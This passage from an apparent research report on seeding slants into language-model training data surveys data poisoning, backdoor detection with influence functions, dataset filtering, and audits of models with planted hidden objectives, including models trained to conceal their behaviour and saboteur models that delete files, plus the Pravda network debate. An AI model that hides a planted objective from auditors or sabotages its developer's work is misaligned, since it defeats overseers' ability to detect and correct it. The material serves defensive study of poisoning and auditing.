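The accounts behind a dataset may also look suspicious. For example, several new accounts might upload similar files in the same week and like each other's work. Some of this behaviour may break the hub's rules whatever the files contain, because ConductAtlas' copy of the *Hugging Face Content Policy* bans excessive bulk activity and rewarding people for likes.

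However, a university class uploading its coursework could produce much the same pattern, and one patient contributor with a single account would produce none. These signs also concern the uploader rather than the text, and an honest person may unknowingly pass on seeded rows.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a model would have differed if the developer had left out a particular row. In a model trained on the home-repair dataset, a row recommending Tarnwick should noticeably influence the answer to a question about heat pumps, while a row about leaking taps should have almost no influence.

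For a training row and a test question with an expected answer, the estimate is:

change in test loss if the row is left out ≈ (1/N) × g_test · H⁻¹ g_row

N is the number of training rows. The loss is higher when the model gives the expected answer a lower probability. Each g is a gradient, which describes how the loss on the test question or the training row would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradients change as the weights change, which helps determine how far the weights would shift without the row. A positive result means that removing the row would make the expected answer less probable, so the row supports that answer.

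Calculating H⁻¹ exactly for a model with d parameters takes on the order of d³ operations, so it is impossible for a large language model. In 2023 Anthropic researchers published an approximation that they applied to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, first posted April 2025, revised January 2026) used this approximation to look for backdoors. In the main experiment, Li fine-tuned a very small model, T5-small, on 50,000 examples. In 1,000 of them, Li had replaced people's names with a trigger phrase and labelled the text as positive.

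The method reverses the meaning of the test sentences, for instance by adding a negation, and compares each training example's influence before and after. An ordinary example that supported the right answer before the reversal should count against it afterwards. A poisoned example teaches the model to connect the trigger with the word "positive", whatever the sentence means, so its influence should stay strong and in the same direction.

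The first version used one way of reversing the sentences, and only 23 of the 653 examples it flagged (3.5%) were poisoned. Li then combined six transformations and tested them on 1,000 examples, 33 of them poisoned. One version looked for examples whose influence varied unusually between transformations. It caught all 33, and 66% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, which implies about 17 false alarms.

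A stricter version flagged an example only if several kinds of transformation agreed. According to Li, it caught 91% of the poisoned examples with no false alarms. But Li also reports an overall accuracy of 95.0% for this version. The other results imply about 99.7%, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

Li removed the 50 examples that the first of these two versions had flagged and retrained the model. Its share of positive answers returned to about the level of a model trained on clean data. The poisoning had been fairly weak, raising the average share of positive answers on 32 test tasks only from 62.1% to 64.4%.

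The results were worse on other models. In a test on mathematics problems with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, 6 of the 10 most suspicious examples were poisoned, but only 15 of the top 100 were. Even so, after Li removed those 100 and retrained the model, it stopped producing the planted phrase. On TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, Li could not run the combined method because of memory limits. A simpler test caught every poisoned example but was hardly better than flagging everything. Only 5.9% of its flags were correct, and since 5% of the data was poisoned, it must have flagged about 85% of all the examples.

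Li describes the method as needing no prior knowledge of the attack, but the 100 test sentences for the first version were the ones with the highest concentration of trigger words. A real investigator wouldn't know the trigger words.

This matters even more for narratives. A standing slant has no trigger, and an answer that praises Tarnwick would presumably behave like any other opinion when somebody reverses the question, so Li's test might well miss it. An investigator could ask a model about Tarnwick and rank the rows by their influence on its answer, which should work for a slant, but only if the investigator already suspects Tarnwick.

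The developer also has to fine-tune a trial model on the suspect dataset before calculating influence. This can happen before the main training run, but it is slow. Checking 1,000 examples took up to four hours on one data-centre chip, even with a model as small as T5.

### Why most flagged datasets would be innocent

A test with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms if seeded datasets are rare. As an illustration, suppose that 10 of 10,000 datasets are seeded, and that a test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The test would flag 9 seeded datasets and about 500 clean ones.

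| | Seeded | Not seeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 500 | about 509 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 9,490 | about 9,491 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of about 509 flagged datasets, or 1.8%, are seeded. The test is still useful, because reviewers can read 509 datasets in much less time than 10,000, and a dataset that passes is about ten times less likely to be seeded than one picked at random. But a flag alone does not justify accusing the uploader.

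A 5% error rate isn't particularly pessimistic. If the best language model in the tests by Tonneau and colleagues had a precision and recall of 0.73 each, it wrongly flagged about 6% of the documents that didn't support a narrative. Most of its flags were still right because 18% of the documents did support one, which is unsurprising because the researchers had searched for those narratives. If only 1% of the documents in a corpus supported a narrative, the same error rates would mean that only about 11% of the flags were right.

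A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, it would leave about 8 seeded datasets and 25 innocent ones flagged, so roughly a quarter of the flags would be correct. In practice, the same features often cause errors in different tests. For example, a collection of articles about the war in Ukraine might match known propaganda because the articles quote it, and a language model might flag the collection for the same reason.

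### How TildeOpen filtered Russian text

A developer who can't reliably pick out individual documents can remove whole subjects instead. The Latvian company Tilde did this for TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model covering 34 European languages, and described the filter in March 2026. Tilde knew of no earlier language model whose training data had been filtered for state propaganda in this way.

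Tilde's reasons include Russia's restrictive laws and the size of the Pravda network. It cites the French government agency VIGINUM, which exposed more than 190 of the network's websites in February 2024, and later investigators who counted 3.6 million articles in 2024. It also cites an audit in which ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers, though the chatbots may have found those claims through search.

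Tilde filtered the text in two steps:

1. It removed pages in every language from blacklisted websites. These included the Pravda network, Russian state outlets banned by the EU, and sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator. Tilde regards excluding the banned sites as a legal obligation, not an editorial choice.
2. It examined the remaining Russian text and still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western material. It therefore sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds topics from words that tend to occur together. It then removed the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects.

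The second step removed about 5% of the Russian documents, which made little difference to the amount of Russian in the training data. Russian still had 77.5 billion tokens of unique text, more than any of the other languages except Polish, French, German and English.

One objection is that the filter builds Tilde's own judgement into the model. It removes documents based on their subject, whatever they say about it, so it could remove a Russian journalist's article condemning the invasion, or health advice for gay readers, along with the propaganda. Tilde decided which subjects were too contaminated to keep, and another team might have chosen differently. A government could use the same technique to remove criticism of itself.

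A developer who keeps the text, however, accepts the selection that Russian law has already imposed on it. Tilde's choice is at least public, so a developer who builds on TildeOpen can find out which subjects are missing and add other Russian text about them.

It isn't clear that the filter achieved its purpose. Tilde's evaluations test skills such as grammar, reading comprehension, exam knowledge and translation, but not how the model answers questions about the war. Without much Russian text on the subject, the model might rely more on what it learned in other languages. But there would also be fewer other Russian pages to offset any seeded pages that escaped the filter.

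### Giving some text less weight

Two proposed remedies deal with text from unknown authors without trying to recognise propaganda. The first, comment-aware extraction, separates visitors' comments from the publisher's own text, so that a developer can drop the comments or judge their quality separately. A comment could then no longer pass the filters because of the quality of the page around it, as seemed to happen in tests by Graf and colleagues. But separate scoring would not help against a seeded article, and dropping every comment would also remove useful text, such as the answers on some help forums.

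The second remedy, provenance weighting, makes a document count for less if its origin is doubtful. A developer can do this by multiplying each document's loss by a weight:

total loss = w₁ × loss₁ + w₂ × loss₂ + … + wₙ × lossₙ

A document with a weight of 0.1 has about a tenth of its normal effect on each adjustment of the model's parameters. Including such documents less often has a similar effect. Either method would reduce the influence of seeded text without entirely losing honest text from unknown authors. Slocum and colleagues found little sign that models give more weight to reliable sources on their own, so the developer would have to do it.

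But a known origin doesn't make a document neutral. An article on RT's website has a clear origin, yet an anonymous blogger may be more accurate. To reduce RT's weight, somebody has to rate publishers for reliability, which invites the same objection as Tilde's choice of subjects. Text in languages with few established publishers could also lose much of its influence.

Screening and changing the data may not be enough. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that planted traits survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, so they recommend auditing trained models too.

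## How could a seeded model be recognised after training?

The tests an auditor can run depend on how much of the model they can access. Anyone can question a released chatbot, and some services also return the probability of each token. Open weights let an auditor examine what happens inside the model. A developer, or anyone studying a fully open model such as Olmo 3, can also search the training data.

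### Questions with the names swapped

The simplest test is to ask the model two questions that differ only in the names. An auditor who suspects a slant towards Tarnwick could ask why a homeowner might choose its heat pumps over those of Osterby, an equally fictional rival, and then ask the same question with the companies reversed. Judges who don't know what the auditor suspects can compare the reasons, warnings and refusals in the answers. The rest of the wording is identical, so any consistent difference must come from the names.

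The difference may be deserved, however. If Tarnwick's pumps break down less often, a model trained on accurate data will recommend them more. Putting the same questions to several unrelated models helps a little to distinguish seeding from merit. A preference that only one model shows is more suspicious, though that model's developer may simply have used different data.

Testers can also ask a model the same question in several languages and compare the answers, which doesn't require a rival to swap in. CAISI's tests of Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, found Chinese Communist Party talking points far more often in Chinese than in English. But this comparison only detects a slant that varies between languages, so it might miss seeding by someone who published the same articles in every language.

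### How many questions does it take?

An auditor can test a model for slant by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two rival answers, as Graf and colleagues did in their brand test. This needs no judge, and it can detect a preference too weak to appear in most written answers. It requires the weights, or a service that returns probabilities for text the auditor supplies.

The scores for the largest model in that experiment can illustrate how many questions an auditor would need. Suppose the auditor compares a seeded model with an otherwise identical clean one, and that all the questions are independent. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The usual formula for the number of questions per model is:

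n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the clean and seeded models prefer the promoted company. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%.

| Largest model | Clean | Seeded | Questions needed per model (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.5% | 71.5% | about 100 |
| Assistant | 51.3% | 54.0% | about 5,400 |

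The gap is about seven times smaller in the assistant, so the auditor needs roughly fifty times as many questions, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. Graf and colleagues had 60 test questions across their three pairs of companies.

This makes it harder to audit released assistants, which are what most people use. An auditor would struggle to write 5,400 different questions about two aircraft makers, and rewording the same few adds little because a model tends to answer the variants alike. Asking both models the same questions and comparing their answers question by question should reduce the number needed, but probably not to a few dozen. If an assistant shows no significant slant over 100 questions, the auditor can rule out only a large slant.

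Outsiders also rarely have a clean version of the model for comparison. Testing whether the model's score differs from 50% is a poor substitute, because with thousands of questions the test would almost certainly flag the smallest clean assistant in the experiment, which scored 56.5%, as seeded.

All this assumes that the auditor knows which subject to test. Checking 1,000 pairs of rivals with 5,400 questions each would take 5.4 million questions per model.

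### Can auditors find a behaviour they haven't been told about?

To test whether auditors can recognise a seeded model, researchers have planted a behaviour in a model and kept it secret from them. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes the best-known exercise, in which researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models have 52 odd preferences, such as for recipes that contain chocolate. In further training, the researchers rewarded the model for satisfying 47 of these preferences, and it began to satisfy the other five as well. They also trained it to conceal what it was doing.

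Four teams then investigated the model. They knew the general outline of its training stages and had instructions to look for any concerning behaviour. Three teams received the weights and a sample of 4.5 million training documents, of which about 450 (one in 10,000) came from the invented set.

| What the team used | How it found the invented documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and data | Looked at which internal features were active | 1.5 |
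| Weights and data | Listed odd behaviours, then looked at internal features | 31 |
| Answers and data | Got the model to complete supposedly private notes, then searched the data | 10 |
| Answers only | Did not find them | More than 70 |

The internal features come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can often label.

The organisers helped the team that had only the model's answers by giving it one of the model's habits to explain, which was ending poems with lines about the poem itself. The team still did not find the cause, and it identified less than 15% of the related behaviours.

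Access to the data seems to have mattered more than access to the weights, since one successful team never used the weights it had. But four teams are a small sample, and they differed in size and experience. The team that had only the model's answers came from outside Anthropic. The successful team that relied on answers and data also had some luck, because it first found the documents by searching for a fictional person's name that the model tended to reuse. Marks and colleagues think its next searches would have found them anyway. They also acknowledge that the game may have been unrealistically easy for the teams with data, because the documents stated the key facts outright.

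*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people can't play the same game twice without knowing the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and gave it 56 models to investigate, each a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours. Two of these behaviours are close to narrative seeding: a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and scepticism about AI regulation when specific legislation comes up.

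The agent's instructions stated that its target model had a planted behaviour and listed things that didn't count, such as ordinary refusals. After investigating, the agent could submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The table shows how often the agent succeeded, depending on what it could do besides chat with the model.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
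| Have the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Have it write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Supply the opening words of many of its replies | 51.6% |
| Read the results of a standard set of automated tests | 30.9% |
| Alter its internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Some tools made the agent perform worse because they distracted it. For example, models altered to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads.

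The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted a behaviour. They trained half of the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on conversations demonstrating it, then trained all of them not to admit to it. When the agent could have a model continue raw text, it succeeded with more than 80% of the document-trained models. Across all the tools, it succeeded with only 22.2% of the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger of two kinds of concealment training.

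Seeded web pages resemble the documents and a seeded post-training dataset resembles the conversations, so a slant from a post-training dataset may be harder to discover. However, the documents in *AuditBench* were reports about the model itself, which it could repeat when the agent had it continue a text. A model trained on articles praising Tarnwick has learned no description of its own slant, so it may not disclose the slant even if it was never trained to conceal it.

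The agent also achieved these success rates under favourable conditions. Every model had a planted behaviour and the agent knew it, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting files, and mixed them with two that had no such training. A human auditor had two hours and the results of about 2,100 automated test conversations per model to identify the saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the other two.

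The automated system's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but those flags had little effect on the averages. A slant on one narrow subject could be missed in the same way, since it would barely change a score averaged over hundreds of subjects. A human reader would also find it harder to spot than a deleted file, and these saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did.

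### Slants with an unknown trigger

An auditor looking for a backdoor can't try every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ triggers of just three tokens.

One of the behaviours in *AuditBench* shows how a search might avoid this problem. The models gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this by chatting with them. When it had the models write the user's side of the conversation instead, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, presumably because such users had been common in the training data. The agent then tested how the models treated people from different companies. With the tool for generating user messages, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

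This worked for a condition that makes sense in ordinary language. A trigger made of random characters might not appear in the model's text, and an auditor who saw it could easily dismiss it as an error.

### Comparing a model with its parent

An auditor who has the weights of both a derivative and its parent can look directly for what changed. Each layer of a language model produces a set of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. The auditor runs the same neutral text through both models and subtracts the parent's activations from the derivative's. This removes what the models have in common and leaves a difference that reflects the later training. The auditor then has to interpret that difference, for example by adding a scaled-up copy of it to the derivative's activations and reading what the derivative writes.

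*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes training models on the false report about a Kansas abortion vote and giving an AI agent access to such differences. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, this agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. But they also warn that models fine-tuned on one narrow subject may be unusually easy to read. Forty answers about Tarnwick among 20,000 on home repair would presumably leave a much fainter trace.

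Comparing a fine-tuned model with its parent can reveal accidental differences as well as deliberate ones. When Sheshadri and colleagues compared three of their own models with the original, they found that fine-tuning had also led the models to invent facts and go off topic. The comparison does not show any slant inherited from the parent. For example, comparing a fine-tuned Kimi model with Kimi itself would not reveal the official Chinese positions that both contain.

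Other tools examine a model's activations without needing its parent. In *AuditBench*, they helped somewhat with document-trained models that had the weaker concealment training. For instance, the agent recognised one model's scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 of 16 with a tool that describes activations in plain language. The researchers had used this model while developing their tools, so these figures may overstate the tools' performance. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts by supplying the opening words of many replies, which doesn't require the weights.

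### Finding out which model is the parent

This comparison requires knowing the parent model, and uploaders often leave out such details. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) examined 317,133 language models on Hugging Face and found that more than half of the entries for licence and derivation method were blank.

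Their program fills some of these gaps using a model's configuration file, which lists the settings that software needs to load the model. Derivatives tend to lose some general settings and gain others specific to a task or to compression. The program predicted the type of model with 97.7% accuracy and its intended task with 91.3%, using the setting names and the labels on the model's page. It also predicts whether somebody fine-tuned, merged or compressed the parent.

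These predictions can narrow down the possible parent models but don't identify a single one, because thousands of models share an architecture. They also work better when an uploader has been careless than when one is dishonest, because a dishonest uploader can edit the configuration file or choose misleading labels.

The weights are harder to disguise. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, propose a test for whether a suspect model C is a fine-tuned version of a model P. It starts by constructing a third model from the difference between their weights:

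θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

Here θ_P and θ_C are the weights of the two models, and θ₀ is the set of weights that P had before its training began. If C really came from P, this third model should contain what C lost or changed during fine-tuning. The researchers give all three models the same test inputs and convert their responses into vectors, which are lists of numbers. They then check whether the vectors approximately satisfy:

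knowledge in P = knowledge retained in C + knowledge in the difference model

If the match exceeds a chosen threshold, the test accepts C as P's descendant. Shang and colleagues report that the test worked reliably on image classifiers, image generators and language models, even when somebody had tried to hide a model's origin by deleting some of its weights. They also designed it to reject false claims of parentage, such as when a developer presents a model's grandparent as its parent.

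The theorem shows that a true descendant must satisfy the equation, but not that every model satisfying it is a descendant. The evidence that unrelated models fail the test comes from the experiments. The test also needs both models' weights, as well as P's starting weights, which may be available only from P's developer.

An auditor without access to the weights can look for unusual inputs to which two models give the same response, a technique called fingerprinting. Shang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can change those responses. The weight-based tests will not identify the teacher of a distilled model, since the two models may share no weights.

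### Tracing an answer back to the training data

If the training corpus is open, an auditor who finds a suspicious answer can start looking for its source by searching the corpus for the answer's wording. Ai2's tool OLMoTrace does this for the Olmo models by finding passages in the training data that match parts of an answer word for word. Like any search for exact wording, it misses reworded claims, and a common phrase can match by coincidence.

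Semantic search is less affected by rewording than keyword search. It uses a small model to represent the meaning of each document as numbers, then retrieves the documents closest to a query. Marks and colleagues tested both kinds of search on their invented documents. The results had to contain enough relevant documents for a person to notice; one in seven would be plenty, but one in 500 would be too few. Searching for keywords from the model's odd behaviours usually failed, though "Python" together with "CamelCase", a style of writing code, succeeded. A semantic search for a description such as "recommending popular movies" often worked. With either method, the auditor generally had to know roughly what to look for.

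Matching a model's answer to a text in the training data shows that the text was there, but not that it caused the answer. Influence functions can estimate which training examples affected the answer most. The most direct test is to remove the suspected examples, retrain the model and ask the question again.

Sheshadri and colleagues went through most of this process by accident. While checking conversations with their models, they noticed that some models finished a reply and then added an invented message from the user. They traced this to a mistake in the training data. In the affected datasets, an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. They corrected the data and retrained the models. On prompts chosen to provoke the problem, the worst-affected model's rate fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

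A slant would usually be harder to confirm this way. The invented messages were easy to recognise, and there were many faulty examples. Removing forty answers about Tarnwick, by contrast, might change the model's preferences by only a few percentage points, which the auditor would again need thousands of questions to measure. Training results also vary by chance, so the auditor should retrain several times both with and without the suspected examples. This is practical for a small post-training dataset, but rarely for a full pretraining corpus. The auditor can test a smaller model instead, although Graf and colleagues' results suggest that slants persist differently in models of different sizes.

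Most of these steps are impossible for outsiders when the developer keeps the training data secret.

| Step | Open weights and data | Open weights, secret data | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a slant | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not with probabilities |
| Compare activations with the parent's | Yes | Yes, if the parent is also open | No |
| Search the training text | Yes | No | No |
| Estimate which examples mattered | Yes | Only for texts the auditor already suspects | No |
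| Retrain without them | Yes, if affordable | No | No |

An outsider can still search Common Crawl, but can't tell which of its pages the developer kept. With the weights, they can also test whether the model gives a suspect article an unusually high probability, which might indicate that the model was trained on it.

Famous text makes this kind of test look more reliable than it is. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) explains that the opening lines of well-known novels are quoted so widely that models predict them exceptionally well. It therefore takes its ordinary test sentences from six novels, leaving out the first and last tenth of each. These sentences appear in a training corpus tens of times rather than thousands, which is closer to what an investigator would face. The official slogans in Waight and colleagues' memorisation test have the same problem, so an investigator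 should test sentences that appear only in the suspect article.

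## How could anyone show that a slant was planted deliberately?

A slanted passage may end up in a corpus by accident, and a model's slant may have no single author. To show that somebody planted a slant deliberately, an investigator has to establish four separate claims.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The material is in the training data | A match in an open corpus, or a model that reproduces a distinctive passage | The same wording came from another source, or a search tool fetched it |
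| It changed the model | The slant weakens when the developer retrains without the material | Other text or the developer's own post-training caused the slant |
| Its publication was coordinated | Shared accounts, templates, schedules or payments | Separate people copied a news agency or hold the same opinion |
| Its publishers meant to reach models | A contract, filing, internal message or public statement | They wrote for human readers or search engines |

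People often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the others. Waight and colleagues, for example, showed that an open corpus contained news text coordinated by the Chinese government, but they did not show that the government intended the text for models.

A publisher that intends to reach models may want chatbots' search tools to find its pages, or it may want developers to train models on them. Only the second aim is narrative seeding, though one website can serve both.

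Evidence of intent is usually indirect. Its strength depends on how much more likely it is if the publisher was aiming at models than if the publisher wasn't:

odds of intent afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence | aimed at models) / P(evidence | did not)

Suppose that 90% of publishers who target models build websites that are unpleasant to read, but so do 60% of publishers who are only cutting costs. Finding such a website multiplies the odds of intent by only 1.5. If a contract mentioning chatbots turned up for 10% of the publishers who target models and 0.1% of the rest, finding one would multiply the odds by 100. These percentages are invented, but real evidence also varies in how well it distinguishes the two groups.

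### Was the Pravda network built for machines?

The best-known argument that someone is seeding models deliberately concerns the Pravda network. It comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a report by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation.

The project's researchers found 97 sites in the network. They counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours and estimated that the whole network published more than 3.6 million a year. The estimate is rough because one Serbian-language site supplied 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample. The researchers think the estimate is too low. The site aimed at the United States, which was not in the sample, published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together.

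Hardly anyone seemed to read the sites. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the 67 Telegram channels linked from the network's homepages had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites had no search function, their pictures overlapped, and scrolling sometimes didn't work. The researchers contrasted this with the polished website of the Russian state broadcaster RT. They concluded that the sites were most likely intended for search engine crawlers and programs that collect text for language models. They called this practice "LLM grooming".

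There is strong evidence that the network is coordinated. The sites look almost identical, repost the same material and repeat the same translation errors, such as "BRIKS" for BRICS. The network's working X accounts all followed one another. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* adds that the network shares its content automatically and keeps moving between web domains, which also suggests central control. Independent enthusiasts would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

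The evidence about the intended audience is weaker. The project's own report suggests two other motives, which could coexist with the first. The operators may want to spread their claims widely enough that people and sites such as Wikipedia come across them, or to make the claims more believable by repeating them in many places. A contractor paid by the article would also have little reason to fix the scrolling.

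The researchers also cite timing as evidence, dating the network to February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. A footnote in their report gives early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, but the age of the oldest domains fits the later date. Even if the later date is right, the operators may have had search engines in mind. The network's reported founder began his career in web development and search engine optimisation, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

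DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network aims to shape chatbots' answers. The English site gives crawlers a list of its pages, but this is weak evidence of that aim, because ordinary shops and newspapers do the same to help search engines find their pages.

### A third of answers, or one in twenty?

*Росія отруює чатботи пропагандою*, from the Ukrainian outlet PSM7, recounts a March 2025 test in which NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, checked whether ten chatbots would repeat 15 of the network's false claims. According to The Decoder, the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of their answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2% and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2%.

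Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard's conclusion that the network was "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots. NewsGuard's phrase refers to pages that a chatbot looks up, rather than the training data mentioned in Meduza's headline.

The audit also couldn't show where the chatbots got the claims. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that, according to NewsGuard, the network writes nothing original and collects material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. A chatbot that repeats one of these claims may therefore have got it from the original source or from someone else's copy.

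In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) offered a different explanation based on data voids, the gaps in reliable text that poor sources can fill. The idea comes from research on search engines and applies equally to chatbots that use them. If the only pages about an alleged laboratory in Armenia are pro-Kremlin, such a chatbot will find those pages whether or not their publishers were targeting chatbots.

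On 22 April 2025 the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 through the chatbots' public websites. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. They read each answer to see whether it supported the false claim and whether it cited a Pravda site.

Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited the network. The citations depended on the type of question. Each question produced 32 answers, which determined the totals in the third column.

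| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Very specific claims from Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |
| Well-known claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |

The researchers argue that successful grooming would produce citations across all kinds of questions. Since the citations appeared only for obscure claims, they attribute them to data voids. They also note that the network translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, rather than focusing on subjects that other media neglect.

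Their evidence is good reason to doubt that chatbots often repeat the network's claims to ordinary users, but it is a weaker argument against deliberate seeding. A seeder's pages should have the most effect where few other pages compete with them, so successful seeding could produce the same pattern. A data void explains why a page appears in a chatbot's answer, but not why someone published it. The researchers accept that a campaign could target data voids, though they don't think this one does.

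The two tests produced different results partly because they measured different things. Alyukov and colleagues included well-known claims, which chatbots handle better, and they criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. They also object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of questions or its scoring rules, and that it counted answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. NewsGuard reported a separate figure of 48.2% for answers that identified the disinformation, which is hard to reconcile with the last objection, but outsiders can't check this without the scoring rules.

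Citing the network and supporting false claims were also largely separate problems. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so the other 17 answers that supported false claims must have drawn on something else. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, while Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers. The researchers can't rule out that some chatbots made things up. Because the chatbots could search the web, neither NewsGuard's test nor this one shows what any model learned in training.

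### Later tests

Later researchers have mostly confirmed that chatbots with search tools are vulnerable on obscure subjects. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes a test that used only data voids, asking about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims and repeated the claim in about 70% of them.

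Repeating a claim doesn't always mean endorsing it. Of Mistral's answers that repeated a claim, 48% presented it as true, compared with 28% of Claude's. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral sometimes answered that there was no evidence and sometimes stated the capture as fact, so an auditor who asked only once could have reported either result.

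A journalist at the German public broadcaster NDR asked chatbots 30 questions, and only two of the answers cited the network, according to Centrum.cz. After analysing the network's German articles, she still concluded that they were written mainly for chatbots. The low number of citations doesn't contradict her conclusion, because a campaign can fail to achieve its aim.

The largest of these tests concerns Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The rate did not rise before the election, so the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages. This supports the explanation based on search, although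 a campaign already running for years would not necessarily have sped up before a vote.

In another test, the British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026).

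The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots give 500,000 or more Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month in the European Union. The calculation multiplies rough figures from a news survey, Google search trends and other sources, so the total could be far off. More importantly, even an accurate total would not show that anyone planted the slant deliberately, because an answer can be influenced by Russian text that nobody wrote for a chatbot.

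Coordination in the Pravda network is well established, and some of its pages are in Common Crawl. The network was plausibly intended to reach machines, but the evidence fits search engines as the target nearly as well as training corpora. None of these tests measured the network's effect on what models learn.

### When somebody states the aim

A written statement of purpose avoids much of this guesswork. The clearest example comes from an Israeli government campaign in the United States, where the Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people working for foreign governments to register and file their contracts.

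In September 2025 a company called Clock Tower X registered for a $6 million contract on behalf of Israel, through the communications firm Havas. Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches and ChatGPT* (2025) reports that Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager, runs the company. Responsible Statecraft quotes the contract as including "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

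According to IBTimes UK's *Israel Pays Trump's Ex-Campaign Chief $46.5M to Shape What ChatGPT Says*, neither party has formally defined "GPT framing" or publicly called the campaign an attempt to manipulate AI systems. But the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* reports that Parscale confirmed using the websites to influence search results and chatbots. "Manipulate" is the newspaper's word. Parscale calls getting accurate information into search and AI systems "ethical and critical", so he evidently accepts the aim but rejects the accusation of deceit.

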